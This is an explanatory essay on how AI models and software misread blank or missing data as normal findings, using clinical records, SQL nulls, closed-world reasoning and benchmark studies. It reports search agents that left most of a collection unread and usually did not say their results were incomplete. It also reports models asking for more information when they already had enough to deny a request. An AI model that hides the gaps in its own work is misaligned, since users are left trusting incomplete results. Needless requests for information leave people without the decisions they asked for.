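# How AI models misread missing information as a normal finding

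## What a blank in the data can mean

A blank is a place in data, such as a medical record, survey table or set of search results, where a value could be but isn't. It may be a null (the marker databases use for "no value here"), an empty piece of text, an empty list, a zero typed as a placeholder, or something a written note doesn't mention. An absence-coded input uses a blank to represent the lack of something, without stating what is lacking and why. AI models that work from such inputs sometimes treat the blank as if it reported a normal, healthy or negative finding. Programs that don't use AI can make the same error, even if all they do is count.

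In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes who has had her left leg amputated below the knee comes to a clinic for a foot check. The clinic's form has fields for ulcer, pulse and sensation on each foot. The nurse finds no ulcer and a good pulse on the right foot, but the patient cannot feel the test filament on her sole. The nurse leaves the left-foot fields blank. Software counts one abnormal finding for the right foot and zero for the left, which makes the left look healthier.

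*Practical guidelines on the prevention and management of diabetes-related foot disease* (Schaper, van Netten et al., 2023) summarizes the advice of the International Working Group on the Diabetic Foot, which sorts patients into four categories of ulcer risk. A patient with normal protective sensation and no sign of peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) is in category 0 and needs a check once a year. A patient with only loss of sensation is in category 1 and needs a check every 6 to 12 months. A patient who has lost sensation and has had an amputation, minor or major, is in category 3, the highest, and needs a check every 1 to 3 months. The woman belongs in category 3, but software that had only her numb right foot and three blanks as input would put her in category 1.

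The guideline's screening intervals rest on expert opinion, and an amputation leads to category 3 only alongside lost sensation or arterial disease. Still, her left leg is the only reason she needs checks at least twice as often, and it adds nothing to the software's count.

The zero is also arbitrary. If a blank means "nothing there", then a blank pulse field could just as well mean "no pulse", which the guidelines treat as a sign of arterial disease, and a blank sensation field could mean "no sensation". Read that way, the left side has two abnormal findings out of three, since "nothing there" is a normal finding only in the ulcer field. Both totals are wrong because there is no left foot to examine.

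### Six ways to leave a field empty

The left-foot fields are blank because the thing to be measured does not exist, which is called structural absence. If the pulse field for the right foot were also blank, there could be five other explanations. The nurse may have run out of time to feel for the pulse, which makes it an unmeasured value. She may have felt it and told the doctor, but typed nothing. The patient may have refused to take off her shoe. The nurse may have typed a result that was then lost between the clinic's software and the hospital's. Or the staff may usually record only what is wrong, in which case the blank is a true negative, meaning that someone checked and the pulse was fine. The software counts all six situations as true negatives.

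Blanks in real hospital data arise in most of these ways. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* (Zamanian, von Kleist and colleagues, 2024) lists ten scenarios and sorts them by whose action or inaction causes the gap. For example, patients refuse tests, physicians skip measurements that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis they have in mind, and equipment runs short. Staff also rely on observations they never enter, and data scientists later delete illegible or impossible entries, such as a negative age.

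### How null, zero and the empty list merge them

Databases have had this problem for as long as they have had nulls. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022) illustrates three readings of a null with a column for a person's spouse. The null can mean that the person has a spouse whose name is unknown, that the person is unmarried and so no value exists, or that there is no way to tell which is true. *Adding HL7 version 3 data types to PostgreSQL* (2010) ranks these readings by degree of knowledge. "No information" ranks lowest, "unknown" can still be improved into an actual value, and "nonexistent" counts as perfect knowledge, like a known number. Another examination could fill in the woman's right pulse, but none will improve on what the clinic already knows about her left one.

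People who work with databases do not agree on what a null means. *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 175 of them, mostly practitioners, and let them tick several meanings. About 84% ticked "the value does not exist", 64% "nothing is known about the value", 30% "the value exists and could be anything" and 25% "the data is dirty". Participants chose 23 combinations of meanings. One wrote that it is "impossible to know what NULL means without understanding the intent" of whoever entered it.

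Empty strings, empty lists and zeros can be ambiguous too. Toussaint and colleagues mention that some database systems use an empty string in place of a null, so an empty text field is just as ambiguous as a null. An empty list of wounds could mean that someone inspected the foot and found it intact, that nobody inspected it, or that the patient does not have that foot. A zero is worse because it looks like a measurement. Statisticians can safely write zero for a missing value if they keep a second column that flags whether somebody observed the value. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) follows this convention, with a flag of 1 for observed and 0 for missing. If the flag is written first, (1, 0) is an observed zero and (0, 0) is a missing value, but without the flag both appear as 0.

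*Investigating potential causes of Sepsis with Bayesian network structure learning* (2024) used hospital data in which a zero meant that a diagnosis or procedure did not apply to the patient. Other entries were missing, and the researchers could not tell whether these also meant "does not apply" or meant that nobody had collected the information. On clinical advice, they assumed "does not apply" and filled in zeros. That may well have been right for most patients, but nobody can check it from the resulting table.

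A patient with no left foot and a patient whose left foot nobody examined can both be recorded as (null, null, null). A program that receives only this row cannot tell the two patients apart, whatever its size or training, because their data are identical. At best, it can learn which reason for the blanks is more common and guess that one.

The rest of the woman's record may explain the three blanks. The World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-10, has a category for people who have lost a limb, Z89, which appears in the French terminology catalogue CISMeF's *Acquired absence of limb*. If her list of diagnoses contains that code, software that checks the list can find the explanation. The category excludes people born without a limb, who have separate codes (Q71 to Q73), so a program that checks only for Z89 will still misread their blanks.

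In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a comparison with a null gives "unknown" rather than true or false. Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026) point out in *Time to Move on* that SQL then treats "unknown" in two opposite ways. In a query it counts as false, so a search for feet with an ulcer skips the woman's left foot, and so does a search for feet without one. In a validity rule it counts as true, so a rule that every pulse must be "present" or "absent" accepts the blank.

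Arithmetic also treats nulls inconsistently. The sum of 30 and a null is 30, but the sum of two nulls is null. If the clinic's software codes each abnormal finding as 1 and adds up the blank left-foot fields, it gets a null, and someone might notice. If it counts the fields that match "abnormal", it gets 0. Whether the gap stays visible may depend on which function a programmer happened to choose.

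Aref and colleagues want to abolish nulls. In their design, each kind of fact has its own table, and a missing value is a row that is not there. This gets rid of the strange logic of nulls, but it does not record why a row is missing, and whoever queries the table still has to decide what the absence means.

### Closed and open worlds

There are two standard ways to interpret a blank. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not listed is taken to be false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. The terms come from the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, who defined both in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a report that became a book chapter in 1978. In it, he also worked out when the closed-world assumption is safe.

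His everyday example is an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not go there. Another example has four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a table in which *a* and *b* teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is the empty set, because no entry records that anybody does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is *c* and *d*, which is what most people would expect. More exactly, the closed-world assumption adds the negation of any simple positive statement that cannot be proved from the database.

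This saves a lot of space, since negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. But as Reiter pointed out, the shortcut "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether *a* teaches student C, it could not use the shortcut there. Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, in *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, add that a source often has complete knowledge of only part of its domain. A foot clinic's list of ulcers might be complete for the feet its nurses examined that day but useless for all others.

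Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. If a database contains only the statement "P holds of *a* or of *b*", neither half is provable, so the assumption adds that P holds of neither, which contradicts the original statement. Similarly, a clinician might note that a patient has an ulcer on one foot without specifying which. A closed-world program can't prove that the ulcer is on the left foot or that it is on the right, so it concludes that neither foot has one.

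Neither assumption works for the amputated left foot. A closed-world program reports that the foot has no ulcer, and an open-world program reports that its ulcer status is unknown, but both treat the foot as present. In Reiter's set-up, a query ranges over a fixed list of objects, such as the four teachers. The mistake here is in that list, because the software includes two feet for every patient before it checks any findings.

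### A standard that keeps the reasons apart

The standards organization HL7 publishes FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) defines 15 codes for why an expected value is missing. A software developer can attach one to the empty element with an extension in HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack*. The codes apply to the foot check roughly as follows.

| Kind of blank | On the foot form | Closest FHIR code |
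|---|---|---|
| Structural absence | There is no left foot | not-applicable |
| Unmeasured value | Nobody felt for the right pulse | not-performed; for a question, not-asked |
| Measured but not recorded | The nurse felt the pulse and typed nothing | No exact match; as-text if the finding is in the written notes |
| Asked and refused | The patient kept her shoe on | asked-declined |
| Failed transmission | The result got lost between two systems | error |
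| True zero or negative | The nurse looked and found no ulcer | None needed: the field holds the finding itself |

HL7's example of "not-applicable" is the date of a man's last menstrual period. The codes help only if someone enters them, and a hurried user can always choose the general code "unknown". Even if the codes are entered, exporting the record to a plain spreadsheet with one column per measurement can turn them all into the same empty cell.

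### Why statistics has no good place for the missing foot

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on. Let M = 1 mean that a value is missing, and let O be the recorded values and H the hidden ones. Data are missing completely at random if P(M = 1 | O, H) = P(M = 1), so nothing about the patient affects the chance of a gap. They are missing at random, a rather misleading name, if P(M = 1 | O, H) = P(M = 1 | O), so the recorded values account for any pattern in the gaps. They are missing not at random if the chance still depends on H once O is known. The survey *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) still uses these three classes.

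Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give a clinical example of each:

- Missing completely at random: a laboratory technician forgets to record a result, for reasons unconnected with the patient.
- Missing at random: a patient's height is missing, but it is related to weight and sex, which the record contains.
- Missing not at random: nobody measures a patient's lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) because the clinician expects it to be normal.

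In the lactate case the blank does hint at a normal value, provided that the clinician's guess was good.

All three definitions mention H, a true value behind the gap. In Zamanian and colleagues' notation, every variable has a value for every patient, and the dataset either shows or masks that value. But after her amputation, the woman has no left-foot pulse to mask. An analyst could force the case into "missing at random", since the amputation is on record and predicts the blank perfectly. The usual remedy for such data is imputation, which would fill the blank with a left-foot pulse estimated from similar patients. That estimate could be neither accurate nor inaccurate, because there is no true value to compare it with.

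Drug regulators distinguish more carefully between missing data and "data that do not exist". ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on clinical trials that the FDA has adopted as guidance in the United States, defines missing data as data that would be meaningful for the analysis but that nobody collected. Its main example of data that do not exist is death. Nobody can measure a variable after the patient has died, and analysts should not generally regard those measurements as missing. Zamanian and colleagues, by contrast, list death among the reasons for a missed follow-up visit, along with transfers and patients giving up treatment.

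After more than five years of working with the guideline, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked for clarification in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. Trial staff still disagree about whether the guideline's phrase "existence of the measurements" covers only cases like a dead patient's blood pressure or also a visit that the patient missed. Some even argue that a mishandled laboratory sample counts as a measurement that does not exist.

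### How blanks reach AI models

A prediction model uses a fixed list of inputs to compute a number, usually the probability of some outcome. Digitale and colleagues, for instance, predict whether a child in intensive care will soon manage without a breathing tube. Many such models need a number for every input, so someone has to fill in each blank before the model can run.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can describe a wound when given a photograph and a question. A blank in its input can be a photograph that never arrived or a body part that the photograph does not show.

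A language model generates text in response to text. A language model agent also calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or another program, and uses their output to choose its next step. When a search finds nothing, the tool may return only an empty pair of brackets, and the agent has to work out from the surrounding text whether the item does not exist or the search failed to reach it.

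## When absence is evidence and when it is not

A blank is evidence against a disease only if blanks are less common among people who have the disease than among people who don't. A likelihood ratio expresses the comparison (the vertical bar means "given"):

LR = P(blank | disease) / P(blank | no disease)

A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the probability of disease, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the odds of disease by the ratio gives the new odds, which can be converted back to a probability. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 0.5 gives odds of 0.5 to 9, or a risk of about 5.3%.

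A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a muscle disease. Its form has a box for trouble climbing stairs, which staff tick if the patient reports it and otherwise leave blank. If staff ask everyone and tick the box for 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the well ones, the box stays blank for 10 sick patients and 810 well ones. A patient with a blank box then has a 10 in 820, or 1.2%, chance of having the disease.

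Now suppose that staff have time to ask only 20% of patients, sick or well. They don't ask 80 of the sick patients, and 2 of the 20 they ask don't have the symptom, so 82 sick patients have blanks. The same calculation gives 882 blanks among the well patients. A patient with a blank now has an 8.5% risk of being sick (82 in 964), which is barely lower than before anyone looked at the form.

The form also has a field for grip strength. It is blank for 30 of the 100 sick patients (30%), because they cannot perform the test, and for 45 of the 900 well patients (5%), perhaps because the device was broken that day. Of the 75 patients with a blank field, 30 are sick, so a blank means a 40% risk.

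| Reason for the blank | Blanks among 100 sick | Blanks among 900 well | Likelihood ratio | Risk after a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff asked everyone about the symptom | 10 | 810 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Staff asked 20% of patients | 82 | 882 | 0.84 | 8.5% |
| Some patients could not do the strength test | 30 | 45 | 6 | 40% |

A program that reads every blank as normal would lower its estimate of the risk each time. For the symptom box, that is right if staff ask every patient, but the estimate would fall far too much if they ask only a fifth. For the strength test, the program would lower the estimate when it should raise it. Even if staff ask 90% of patients, the risk after a blank symptom box is 2.3%, nearly double what it would be if they asked everyone.

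The grip strength test can mislead in this way because it has three possible outcomes: a strong result, a weak result or no result. Both a weak result and a missing one can point towards disease. The symptom box can only be ticked or blank, so if a tick makes the disease more likely, a blank must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

These percentages depend on whom the staff ask and what they write down, so a reader cannot work them out from the blank alone. Two clinics with identical forms can have quite different percentages.

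### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers call an inference from a lack of evidence an argument from ignorance. The idea goes back to John Locke, and logic textbooks have usually listed it as a fallacy. A typical example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) argued that such reasoning is often reasonable, although his case studies include notorious misuses such as the Salem witch trials. His test for a reasonable argument, as reported in the conference paper *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), is whether evidence would have turned up if the claim were true.

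One of Walton's examples is a railway timetable. If the entry for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. This is the closed-world assumption, which Walton calls epistemic closure.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. On their account, the textbook examples are weak arguments but not unsound ones. One of their own examples is the argument that a drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed. Let *n* be the chance that a test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, *l* the chance that it shows none if the drug is safe, and *h* the prior probability that the drug is toxic. Then Bayes' theorem gives:

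P(toxic | effect seen) = *nh* / [*nh* + (1 − *l*)(1 − *h*)]

P(safe | no effect seen) = *l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*]

Suppose a test detects 70% of toxic drugs (*n* = 0.7) and clears 95% of safe ones (*l* = 0.95). At even prior odds, a positive result makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76% likely that the drug is safe. At those odds, a positive result from any informative test is more convincing than a negative one if the test misses toxic drugs more often than it flags safe ones. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical tests are like this. A second negative result raises the 76% to 91%, but only if the two tests don't tend to miss the same toxic drugs.

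The ghost argument fails by the same arithmetic. Nobody has a test that would disprove ghosts if there were none, so the lack of a disproof is about equally likely whether or not they exist, and the ratio is close to 1. Senator Joseph McCarthy made a similar argument in 1950 when he told the US Senate that nothing in the files disproved one official's Communist connections, but few files would contain such a disproof for anybody.

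People's intuitions roughly follow this account. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments from positive evidence scored slightly higher than arguments from negative evidence (4.53 against 4.27). Source reliability made a much larger difference (5.58 for more reliable sources against 3.21 for less reliable ones).

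Closure can also be a matter of degree. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, the organizer of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied yet, but it means Smith is coming if everybody has. If the odds were even beforehand and half the staff have replied, with replies unrelated to their plans, the chance that he is coming is two in three.

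The picnic is also an exception to a simple reading of Walton's test, in which an absence can support only a negative conclusion. In a second experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 students each rated one version of an argument about a library book. Those who read that the catalogue did not list the book as absent were fairly convinced that it was on the shelf (6.16 out of 10). Those who read that the catalogue did not list it as present were less convinced that it was absent (4.0). A catalogue that flags only absent books is like a nurse who writes down only abnormal findings.

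A famous argument from silence appears in Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze" (1892). Someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night, and the dog there does not bark enough to wake two lads asleep in the loft. Sherlock Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor well, since it would probably have barked at a stranger. His conclusion depends on the dog having been in the stable and awake, and on the lads being light enough sleepers for barking to wake them.

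The philosopher Elliott Sober applied likelihoods to a harder case, the gaps in the fossil record. A fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor, though possibly very weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searchers have a 1% chance of finding an intermediate if the species share an ancestor and a 0.01% chance if they don't. Finding one would multiply the odds of shared ancestry by 100, while failing to find one would multiply them by 0.99.

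In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence is evidence only if finding something was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find much, yet they argue from absence. Brewer thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a starting point for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio requires only a difference between the two probabilities, not a high expectation, but a ratio of 0.99 is such weak evidence that Brewer's alternative has some appeal. It also suits a clinic, where an empty pulse field is at least a reason to find out whether anyone examined the foot.

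*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents arguments from ignorance that are convincing even though the claim could be true without anyone knowing. The presumption of innocence is probably the most familiar example. A court that acquits for lack of proof is applying a rule about who bears the risk of a mistake, not finding that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, a hospital can treat a blank allergy field as a possible allergy because that is safer, without believing that the patient is any more likely to be allergic.

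### From "no record" to "no condition"

The argument "there is no record of an ulcer, so there is no ulcer" has four premises. If the patient had an ulcer, someone would have looked for it, found it, recorded it and passed the record on. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then:

P(blank | ulcer) = 1 − P(looked for) × P(found) × P(recorded) × P(passed on)

If reporting an ulcer takes four steps that each work 90% of the time, only 66% of ulcers are reported and the other 34% are left blank. If staff also never record an ulcer that isn't there, a blank lowers the risk of an ulcer from 10% to 3.7%. One unreliable step can make a blank much weaker evidence. If staff look at only 20% of feet, a blank lowers the risk only to 8.2%, even if every other step works perfectly.

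Finding nothing is evidence of absence only if someone looked. A nurse at a foot clinic will not find an ulcer on a patient who keeps her shoes on. Language model agents often fail to look too. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) found this in *MExAS* when they asked three agents to return every document in a collection that met some condition. The ten collections contained between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. In the largest, the task was to find every statement that its accompanying passage contradicts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol printed a few hundred examples, wrote rules about negations, numbers and dates, and ran them over the whole collection. The model received no text from 287,809 of the documents.

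When searching half of each collection, GPT-6.1-Sol returned an average of 62.8% of the relevant documents across the ten tasks, GPT-6-Astra 69.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 81.9%. The agents seem to have missed most of the rest because they didn't look at them. All three models did well when they had only 100 documents to sort, and the agents returned 91% of the relevant documents when they saw at least half the text. The two OpenAI agents also got worse as the collections grew. GPT-6.1-Sol found 80% of the relevant documents in a tenth of each collection but only 48% in the full collections, so an empty result from a large collection is weaker evidence of absence than one from a small collection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one relevant document exists, and the agent's chance of finding it equals these averages. Ignoring false alarms, an empty result lowers that 10% to about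 2% in the small collection and about 5% in the full one.

A doctor may ask about chest pain, hear "no" and write nothing. Another may hear "a little, on the stairs", decide that the pain is muscular and also write nothing. The blank is informative only if the staff have a convention about what to write down and follow it. Software that receives records from two hospitals with different conventions needs each record's source to interpret a blank correctly.

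A search tool usually returns its best matches even if none of them is any good, so the agent never learns that the search found nothing useful. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages needed to answer 557 questions from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They then compared an ordinary search tool with one that returned a short message that it had found no reliable results. With the message, the share of questions that agents declined to answer rose from 24% to 84%, averaged over Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. These two mostly answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. Answering from memory is different from reading a blank as "no", but it means that a clear report of a failed search may not change what a strong model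 does.

An agent can be built to respect the four premises. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) concerns agents in a simulated household described in text. It lets an agent conclude that an object is not in a place only if the agent inspected that place, received a complete list of its contents and did not see the object on the list. For example, the agent cannot rule out the cupboard after inspecting only a drawer.

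*From Intent to Evidence* (2026) describes a test that rewards research agents for "confidently" proving that something does not exist. In one task, the agent has to search broadly for a report, find no trace of it and conclude that it does not exist. The task addresses a real problem by discouraging agents from inventing the report's contents. But a broad search can miss a real report, and an agent that learned this habit would then conclude that the report does not exist.

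### When a text justifies "no"

A language model that reads a list or a document rarely has probabilities to work with, so it has to judge from the wording whether the text would have mentioned the item. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this and a set of test questions called CROWN-QA. If the evidence does not mention the item, the answer "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for the scope it covers and the question falls within that scope. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

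For example, someone might ask whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the official index of the whole conference does not list one, the answer is "no". The answer would be "unknown" if the same titles came from the top 20 results of a keyword search, or from the official index of the main track, which is complete but does not cover the other tracks.

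A model can make two opposite errors. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence does not cover the question, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no". A test has to measure both, because a model can avoid over-closure by always abstaining and under-closure by always answering "no".

The rule in CROWN-QA is stricter than the likelihood ratio. Suppose a list is known to contain a random 95% of a conference's papers. If a paper had a 10% chance of being at the conference, its absence from the list lowers that chance to about 0.6%, but the correct answer in CROWN-QA is still "unknown". "Unknown" here means that this evidence doesn't settle the question, though it may still allow a very good guess.

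The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 matched pairs of synthetic examples about student records, grants, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two examples in each pair have the same question and the same facts, and neither mentions the item in question. They differ only in coverage, which in the weaker example is partial or unclear in half the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the other half. Unlike the benchmark AbsenceBench, which tests whether models notice an omission, CROWN-QA tests what they conclude from one.

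Min and colleagues tested three models, first without stating the rule and then with various instructions. The table gives the percentages of over-closure and under-closure errors, in that order.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
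| Rule, and "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then a second check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |

Without the rule, all three models tended to answer "no". The instructions mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For example, a second check cut Qwen's over-closure from 26.9% to 8.8% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 42.3%. But the rule plus step-by-step reasoning reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku, compared with no rule.

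Even that combination helped little when the evidence was only implicitly partial. In these pairs, a single phrase shows how much the evidence covers. The complete member has titles from the "master index" of a conference's proceedings, and the partial member has the same titles from its "highlights digest". In the four conditions that Min and colleagues tabulate in their main results, the models were right on 82.4% to 100% of the complete members, where "no" is justified, but on only 0% to 27.9% of the partial members. Two other prompts did better on the partial members. Telling Haiku to answer "unknown" if uncertain raised its score to 39.7%, and a second check raised Qwen's to 57.7%, although Qwen then got only 53.8% of the complete members right.

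The correct answers come from the settings that generated the examples, and Min and colleagues checked only a sample by hand. A "no" based on a highlights digest is harder to defend than one based on an "activity feed", which a reader could reasonably argue might be complete. Scores were low for all four partial source types they used.

The models did better with evidence that was complete but for the wrong scope than with partial evidence. Without the rule, Haiku answered "no" to both members in 68% of the pairs with partial evidence but in only 13% of the pairs with mismatched scope. Noticing that "main track" is narrower than "all tracks" seems easier than noticing that a digest leaves things out. When Min and colleagues asked the models to write down the question's scope, the evidence's coverage and a verdict, their first mistake was most often in describing the coverage.

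CROWN-QA also has 533 sets built from real conference proceedings and drug labels. Each set has one question and three excerpts, none of which contains the phrase the question asks about. One excerpt covers the question's full scope, another is complete for a narrower scope, and the third is only a selection. For example, the excerpts for a question about the warnings section of atropine's drug label are the full section, one of its subsections, and the label's "Highlights", which carry a notice that they are not complete.

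On the proceedings, stating the rule had opposite effects on two models. Qwen answered "unknown" to every question, even when the evidence was complete. Gemma answered "no" for nearly all of the complete excerpts and all of the incomplete ones. Neither model distinguished between the two kinds of excerpt, although Qwen would score perfectly on a test that counted only over-closure.

### Results on larger models

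The three models in CROWN-QA are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) is the closest test of larger models. It has 320 scenarios, each in three versions with the same facts. The model is told to treat anything missing as unknown in one version, as false in another, and as false only for listed kinds of fact in the third. In one scenario, a piece of software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but contains nothing about approval.

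The larger models mostly erred towards caution. In the version with a list, a missing fact counted as false only if it was on the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick never answered "false" when the fact was not on the list. When it was on the list, DeepSeek was right only 62% of the time and Mistral 57%, and their wrong answers were usually "unknown". Maverick, a model from 2025, was right 99.7% of the time, so newer models are not necessarily better at this.

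Belardinelli and colleagues also had the models choose between approving, denying and asking for more information. DeepSeek and Mistral asked for more in 22% and 23% of the cases in which they already had enough to deny the request, while Maverick never did. A needless question is usually less harmful than a missed ulcer, but an agent that keeps asking for more information when the record already justifies a denial is not much use.

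These results do not show that larger models have overcome over-closure. ClosureBench specifies which kinds of fact are complete, so the model doesn't have to infer this from a phrase like "highlights digest". Most of the errors in CROWN-QA began with that inference. A fairer comparison would run the implicit pairs on the strongest models.

The search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested are much closer to the frontier, and they had to judge the coverage of their own searches. In 184 of 200 runs, the final message from the two OpenAI agents did not mention that the search was incomplete, although the agents had left much of the collection unread. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 noted that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned some narrower limitation. Users of the OpenAI agents would usually have received a list of documents with no warning that the agent might not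 have read a document missing from it.

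## Laboratory tests that were never ordered

A hospital prediction model usually has to output a risk for every patient, even when a test result is missing. Suppose that on Wednesday a model estimates the risk that a 70-year-old man on a general ward will die or need intensive care within hours. One of its inputs is lactate, which the emergency department measured on Monday at 3.1 millimoles per litre, a high result. Nobody has ordered the test since. The model's designers can fill in Wednesday's missing value in several ways. The numbers for multiple imputation and the embedding are invented.

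| Method | What the model receives for Wednesday |
|---|---|
| Normal-value imputation | 1.35, the middle of the normal range |
| Mean imputation | 1.6, the average of patients who had the test |
| Multiple imputation | Several estimates, such as 1.9, 2.2 and 2.6 |
| Carrying the last value forward | 3.1, Monday's result |
| Category | "Unknown", instead of "low", "normal" or "high" |
| Missingness indicator | A filler such as 0, plus a 1 that means "missing" |
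| Learned embedding | (−0.8, 0.3), a code for "no lactate result" |

Normal-value imputation deliberately treats a missing result as normal. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, use the midpoint of each test's normal range, which for lactate runs from 0.5 to 2.2. Mean imputation instead treats untested patients as similar to tested ones, who are often sicker. The 1.6 in the table is the average at a Korean hospital discussed below.

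Multiple imputation predicts the man's lactate from his other data, such as his age and pulse. It makes several predictions with some random variation, runs the model on each and averages the resulting risks. Like mean imputation, it bases its estimates on patients who had the test.

Carrying the last value forward keeps Monday's warning sign. That is reasonable if lactate changes slowly, or if doctors repeat the test whenever they expect a change. But the man may have recovered or become much worse since Monday, and the designers still need another method for patients with no earlier result.

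A missingness indicator lets the model learn what a blank predicts, but the lactate field still needs a filler value. A learned embedding removes that need. For each test, the model learns two short lists of numbers, one for "missing" and one for "measured". If the lactate is missing, the model uses the first list as input. If there is a result, the model multiplies the second list by it, so with a list of (0.5, 0.2), a lactate of 3.1 becomes (1.55, 0.62). Training adjusts both lists to improve the predictions, so nobody has to decide in advance what a blank means.

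These methods are less distinct than they appear in the table. If every untested patient gets a lactate of exactly 1.35, a flexible model can learn that 1.35 means "not tested" and treat it differently from 1.34. Digitale and colleagues suggest that this is why mean imputation still gave fairly good predictions in a model built from decision trees, even though it was the worst of their methods at recovering the true values. A simple linear model cannot single out one value this way, so it treats 1.35 as a real measurement.

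### Zero points for a blank

Researchers also treat missing values as normal when they calculate severity scores, which are simple enough to add up by hand. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse failure. *Shotgun transcriptome, spatial omics, and isothermal profiling of SARS-CoV-2 infection* treated missing data for every organ as normal. A patient whose bilirubin nobody measured therefore gets 0 points for the liver, the same as a patient with a normal result.

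The convention can also cover values that nobody could have measured. SOFA scores the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which the best score, 15, means fully alert. *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time* uses data from hundreds of hospitals and enters a 15 for every patient who was sedated or on a breathing tube, although these patients' brain function is the hardest to assess. The researchers did this because hospitals measure the coma score inconsistently, and because counting sedation as brain failure would also be a mistake.

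The Brazilian unit in *One-year survival and resource use after critical illness* did not follow this convention. Staff filled a single missing value with the average of the results before and after it. That works for research but not during treatment, because the next result does not exist yet.

The score's new version, SOFA-2, has explicit rules for missing values. According to the commentary *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, users can replace a missing arterial blood test with a reading from a fingertip oxygen sensor and, in at least some cases, assume that a missing coma score is normal. The oxygen rule is safer because it uses another measurement of the same patient.

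*Predictive Value of SMART-COP for Adverse Outcomes in Older ICU Patients* describes APACHE II, another intensive care score, as the sum of points for 12 physiological variables, age and chronic illness. In any score of this kind, omitting a missing variable has the same effect as entering a normal result.

### The case for assuming normal

Doctors often skip a lactate test because they expect a normal result, so the missing values are not missing at random. A model that ignores whether the test was ordered loses information about the doctor's judgment.

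Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied 6,039 stays on general wards at a hospital in Daegu, South Korea, 217 of which led to an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. Lactate was missing for 83% of the patients who stayed stable but only 7% of those who deteriorated. The paper's counts imply that 17% of patients with a lactate result deteriorated, compared with 0.3% of patients without one.

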